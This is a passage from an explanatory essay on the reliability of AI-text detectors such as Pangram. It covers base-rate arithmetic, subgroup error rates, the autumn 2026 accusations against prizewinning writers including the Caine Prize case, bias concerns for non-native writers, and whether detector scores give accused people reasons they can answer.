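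| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Flags that are right if 10% of texts are by machines | Flags that are right if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 26% | 9% | 24% | 3% |
| The detector in the example | 95% | 1% | 91% | 49% |
| A much stricter detector | 95% | 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% |

Schools rarely know what share of texts is machine-generated, and that share is likely to be higher among essays a teacher already finds suspicious than among all the essays in a course. This uncertainty matters much less with a false positive rate of 0.01%, because nearly all flags are right in both columns. The dispute is then mostly about whether that rate applies to the text in question.

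### Why an average doesn't explain one verdict

Suppose a detector has checked 100,000 human texts, 1,000 of them by people with an unusually formal style. It wrongly flagged 50 of those as machine-generated, and 50 of the other 99,000. Its overall false positive rate is 0.1%, but the rate is 5% for the formal writers and about 0.05% for everyone else. The overall rate is therefore 50 times too low for a formal writer. A formal writer whose text was flagged could point this out if they knew that formality had triggered the flag, but they can't learn that from the overall rate.

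The false positive rates of real detectors also vary with the type of text. Pangram 3.3's rate was 49 times as high on poetry as on Amazon reviews, and its rate on short stories or lab reports could be different from both.

Running the same detector on a text twice adds no evidence, because the same weights normally produce the same score. A different detector may help, but only if it makes different mistakes. If two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts and their errors are unrelated, both will flag the same human text once in 10,000 cases. If both tend to mistake formal prose for machine-generated text, they could wrongly flag the same text almost once in 100 cases.

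The number of false alarms also depends on how many texts people check. If readers ran 1,000 human-written prizewinners through a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%, they should expect about one false alarm. The press would report it, probably without mentioning the 999 correct results.

### The literary disputes of autumn 2026

Several writers faced public accusations in the autumn of 2026, mostly because of Pangram scores. All of them should be treated as unproven.

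On 21 September, the Canadian-Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien won the French Fnac prize for a first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*. Within hours, an anonymous X account that had run extracts through Pangram claimed that AI had written almost all of it, according to Yaktu's *Thélyson Orélien nie avoir utilisé une IA pour écrire son roman* (2026). Orélien denied using AI to produce texts, and his publisher, Grasset, supported him. But by 25 September the novel was out of the running for the Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, according to Kpenou's *IA et création littéraire* (2026). In late October, *El País* reported a Pangram score of 99% for an award-winning novel by the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas, according to Tipismana Urbano's *The Part About the Machines* (2026).

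The best-documented dispute concerns "The Blue Fighter", a story by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza that won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October. Days later, Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had classified the whole story as AI-generated except for an excerpt from another author's poem. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* that Kundizeza denied using AI and suggested that detection technology is biased.

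BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) reports Vara's other grounds. Pangram had rated every earlier Caine winner she tried as fully human, along with a 2021 story by Kundizeza that she found very different in tone. She also noticed many metaphors and many "not X but Y" sentences in the award-winning story. Kundizeza replied that writers use different styles and can improve a great deal in five years.

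The earlier winners are relevant because they are the same kind of writing, but there are few of them, since the prize began in 2000 and usually has one winner a year. Even if Vara tested 25 stories and none were flagged, the false positive rate on such fiction could still be up to about 11%. The sentence patterns can't explain the score because Vara, not Pangram, picked them out, and people wrote such sentences long before chatbots did.

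In a month-long review, the prize's organizers interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story, and an independent forensic investigator analyzed the drafts' metadata. According to the statement on the Caine Prize's *Press* page, four Word drafts, representing up to 27 hours of work, preceded the final submission, and the writing ran from April to June 2025. The review found no evidence of generative AI, and the award stands.

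Records like these cannot rule out every use of AI, but they show how a text developed, which a detector can't determine from the finished version. Kundizeza could also answer questions about his records, whereas neither he nor the board could explain the score, because nobody knew what had produced it. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reports that the prize will now require declarations about AI from publishers and shortlisted writers, and will publish a procedure for handling future concerns.

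Less prominent writers rarely get a forensic review. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter interviewed by NPR, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote it herself. The client told NPR that she chose another writer for experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. She now avoids certain words and em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping her writing will look human.

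Janelle Shane, another writer in the same report, had much clearer evidence of a mistake. In late 2022, a detector classified a passage from her 2019 book as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, told NPR that many detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, and that texts from a model's own training data are unusually predictable to it. A zero-shot detector can therefore misclassify a published book as machine-written. The effect may be the opposite in a trained detector, which is likely to classify a book as human-written if its developers used that book as a human example.

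### Accuracy and the single case

In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the computational linguist Emily Bender (2026) used the Caine dispute to explain how researchers evaluate language software. She argues that people misread claims of accuracy. Accuracy is the share of correct labels in a test, so it depends on the mix of texts tested and doesn't show whether the label on a particular story is correct. She adds that readers need both error rates, because a detector can reduce either one to zero by giving every text the same label.

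Bender criticizes Pangram for publishing case studies that each report only one of the two error rates. In one, Pangram 4 missed two of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash. In another, it flagged none of 25,996 student essays. She finds the second result suspicious because a perfect score often means that something went wrong, such as test texts getting into the training data.

The criticism of one-sided case studies is fair, but Pangram's technical report gives both rates. At Pangram 4's reported false positive rate of 0.0041%, we would expect about one flag among 25,996 essays, with about a 34% chance of none, so the zero isn't very surprising. Leaked test data could also produce a zero, and this calculation doesn't rule that out.

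Bender's objection to another case study, a Pangram article claiming that AI is writing prize-winning fiction, is harder to answer. She points out that the article's only evidence was Pangram's own scores. A detector's flags can't show that it is right about texts of unknown origin, because measuring its errors requires independent knowledge of who wrote them.

### Are some groups of writers at greater risk?

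Bender sees racism as the larger issue, and several African writers and publishers made the same charge during the Caine dispute. They had some reason to distrust detectors. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of them, but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many of those detectors looked for predictable text, and people writing in a second language tend to use simpler sentences and more common words.

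Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers now human writers are on trial* applies the argument to African writers, students and employees, warning that predictable writing is not necessarily artificial. To answer this concern, the blogger Cremieux ran articles from the *Pan African Review* through Pangram, as Whitcomb (2026) describes in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*. Pangram flagged none of the 150 articles from before 2024, a few from 2024, and far more from 2025 and 2026.

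If Pangram mistook the magazine's usual style for machine writing, it should have flagged old articles too. At a false positive rate of 10%, the chance of no flags among 150 articles would be about one in seven million. The test is therefore good evidence against a large bias. It is much weaker evidence against a small one, as a comparison with other tests of Pangram shows:

| Human texts | Number | Wrongly flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate |
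|---|---|---|---|
| Theses in the June 2026 study | 40 | 0 | 7.2% |
| *Pan African Review* articles from before 2024 | 150 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Student essays in Pangram's own test | 25,996 | 0 | 0.01% |

If 1% of texts were machine-written and the detector caught 95% of them, a false positive rate of 2% would mean that only about a third of the texts it flagged were machine-written. At the 0.0041% rate that Pangram reports for web pages, more than 99% would be. The results for the 150 old articles are consistent with either rate.

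The result could also be misleading if Pangram had trained on the old articles as examples of human writing. Cremieux asked Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, who said it hadn't, but outsiders can't check this. *Scanning for Pangram errors* reports no flags in a large number of pre-ChatGPT stories on RoyalRoad, a web fiction site, but raises the same concern about memorization. Whitcomb avoided the problem by testing two of his own science fiction novels, which he wrote years before ChatGPT and never published. Pangram flagged nothing in them, but this shows only how it handles one person's style.

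There is less evidence on how detectors classify what people write now without AI. Whitcomb also tested about 10,000 words of recent, unpublished blog posts that he says he wrote without AI. Pangram flagged none of them, but they are a small sample from one writer. People who read chatbot text every day may pick up its phrases. Tests on old articles can't measure how often a detector would flag their writing, or establish which of the flags since 2024 are correct. Whitcomb notes with amusement that Pangram flagged an article arguing that detectors are biased against African writers. The flag counts against the article's author only if we already trust the detector on such writing, which is the point in dispute.

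Later tests on non-native writers are encouraging. The BBC reports that the June 2026 study found no errors by Pangram or two other detectors on English texts by non-native speakers. GPTZero, the exception, attributed no more than 5% of any human thesis to AI. Pangram's own test of 25,996 student essays produced no flags in any subgroup, including students still learning English, but the limit for each subgroup is looser than the one in the table because each has fewer essays. Liang and colleagues' figure shouldn't be applied to current detectors, but a low overall error rate doesn't show that a detector treats every group equally.

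Equal error rates wouldn't resolve the complaint either. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of each group's texts, but suspicious readers check 10,000 texts by Black writers and 1,000 by white writers, they should expect ten false alarms about Black writers and one about a white writer. A more accurate detector would reduce the harm, but Black writers would still receive most of the false alarms. Some critics in the Caine dispute were objecting to this kind of selective scrutiny.

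### When students complain

In England and Wales, students can take a complaint about their university to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026) reports that the ombudsman published four case summaries in July 2025 about students accused of misconduct involving AI. The ombudsman upheld three of the complaints at least in part, and three of the four cases involved international or second-language students.

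In one case that HEPI describes, the ombudsman partly upheld the complaint and found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers, and so for this student. That finding doesn't require the university to explain how Turnitin's network reached its score. Four published summaries can't show how often universities get such decisions wrong, since students complain mainly when they think a decision was unfair.

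### Error rates or reasons

Pangram couldn't give a university the reasons for a particular score. Its CEO, Spero, calls the classifier a black box and said, "We don't have a ton of interpretability", according to The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away*. Pangram points out suspicious phrases, but the model also responds to patterns in how a document is organized, which the company doesn't fully understand. Spero says a language model asked for 100 arguments produces a narrow range of them, while people's arguments vary widely. This difference may be part of what the network has learned, but it doesn't explain any particular verdict.

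One view is that unexplained decisions are acceptable if the error rates are low enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. Whitcomb argues that anyone can test Pangram on texts of known origin and count the mistakes. A defender of this view could add that bad explanations are worse than none. In the user study by Schoenegger and colleagues, people who saw LIME's explanations became worse at predicting a detector's verdicts. A disciplinary panel might learn more from knowing that a detector wrongly flags one in 10,000 similar essays than from seeing ten highlighted words that may have had no effect on the score.

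The opposing view is that people who face punishment are owed reasons they can answer. Patients take aspirin for their own benefit, while a wrongly accused student is harmed by a system that benefits others. An error rate also gives the student little to dispute. They can argue that it doesn't apply to their kind of writing, but can't easily show this without knowing which features of the essay led to the flag.

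A similar problem arises in a well-known puzzle about legal proof. Suppose 1,000 people attend a concert and only 10 of them paid. If the organizers sue someone picked at random from the audience, there is a 99% chance that this person didn't pay, yet most people would think it wrong to hold them liable on that basis. The figure is based on the audience as a whole, not on anything this person did. A detector's score is better evidence because it depends on the student's own essay. But the student can't see which parts of the essay affected the score, so in practice they are in much the same position as the concertgoer.

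The harm done by a mistaken flag depends on how people respond to it. Neil Clarke edits *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023. He doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but told NPR that some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. In his view, a suspicious submission "should end in rejection, not an accusation". An editor can turn down a story for any reason, so a writer whose story is wrongly flagged loses one sale, but people can lose a career or a degree over a public accusation or a finding of misconduct.

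The June 2026 study recommends using detectors only to prompt further investigation, which lets an institution give reasons for its decision even when the detector provides none. A panel can look at an essay's drafts, compare the essay with the student's earlier work, and ask the student to explain its argument. If the panel finds against the student, it can cite that evidence, and the student can reply to it. But innocent people still have to spend time defending themselves, and the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, has compared the atmosphere around detectors to a witch hunt.

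An investigation can also find no evidence for or against the student, for instance when the student wrote in a program that keeps no drafts. The detector's score is then the only evidence, and a panel that relies on it can't tell the student why the essay looked machine-written. Someone who trusts measured error rates could still accept a guilty verdict if the rates for that kind of essay were low enough, but anyone who thinks the student is owed reasons would have to dismiss the case, even if some students who used AI went unpunished.
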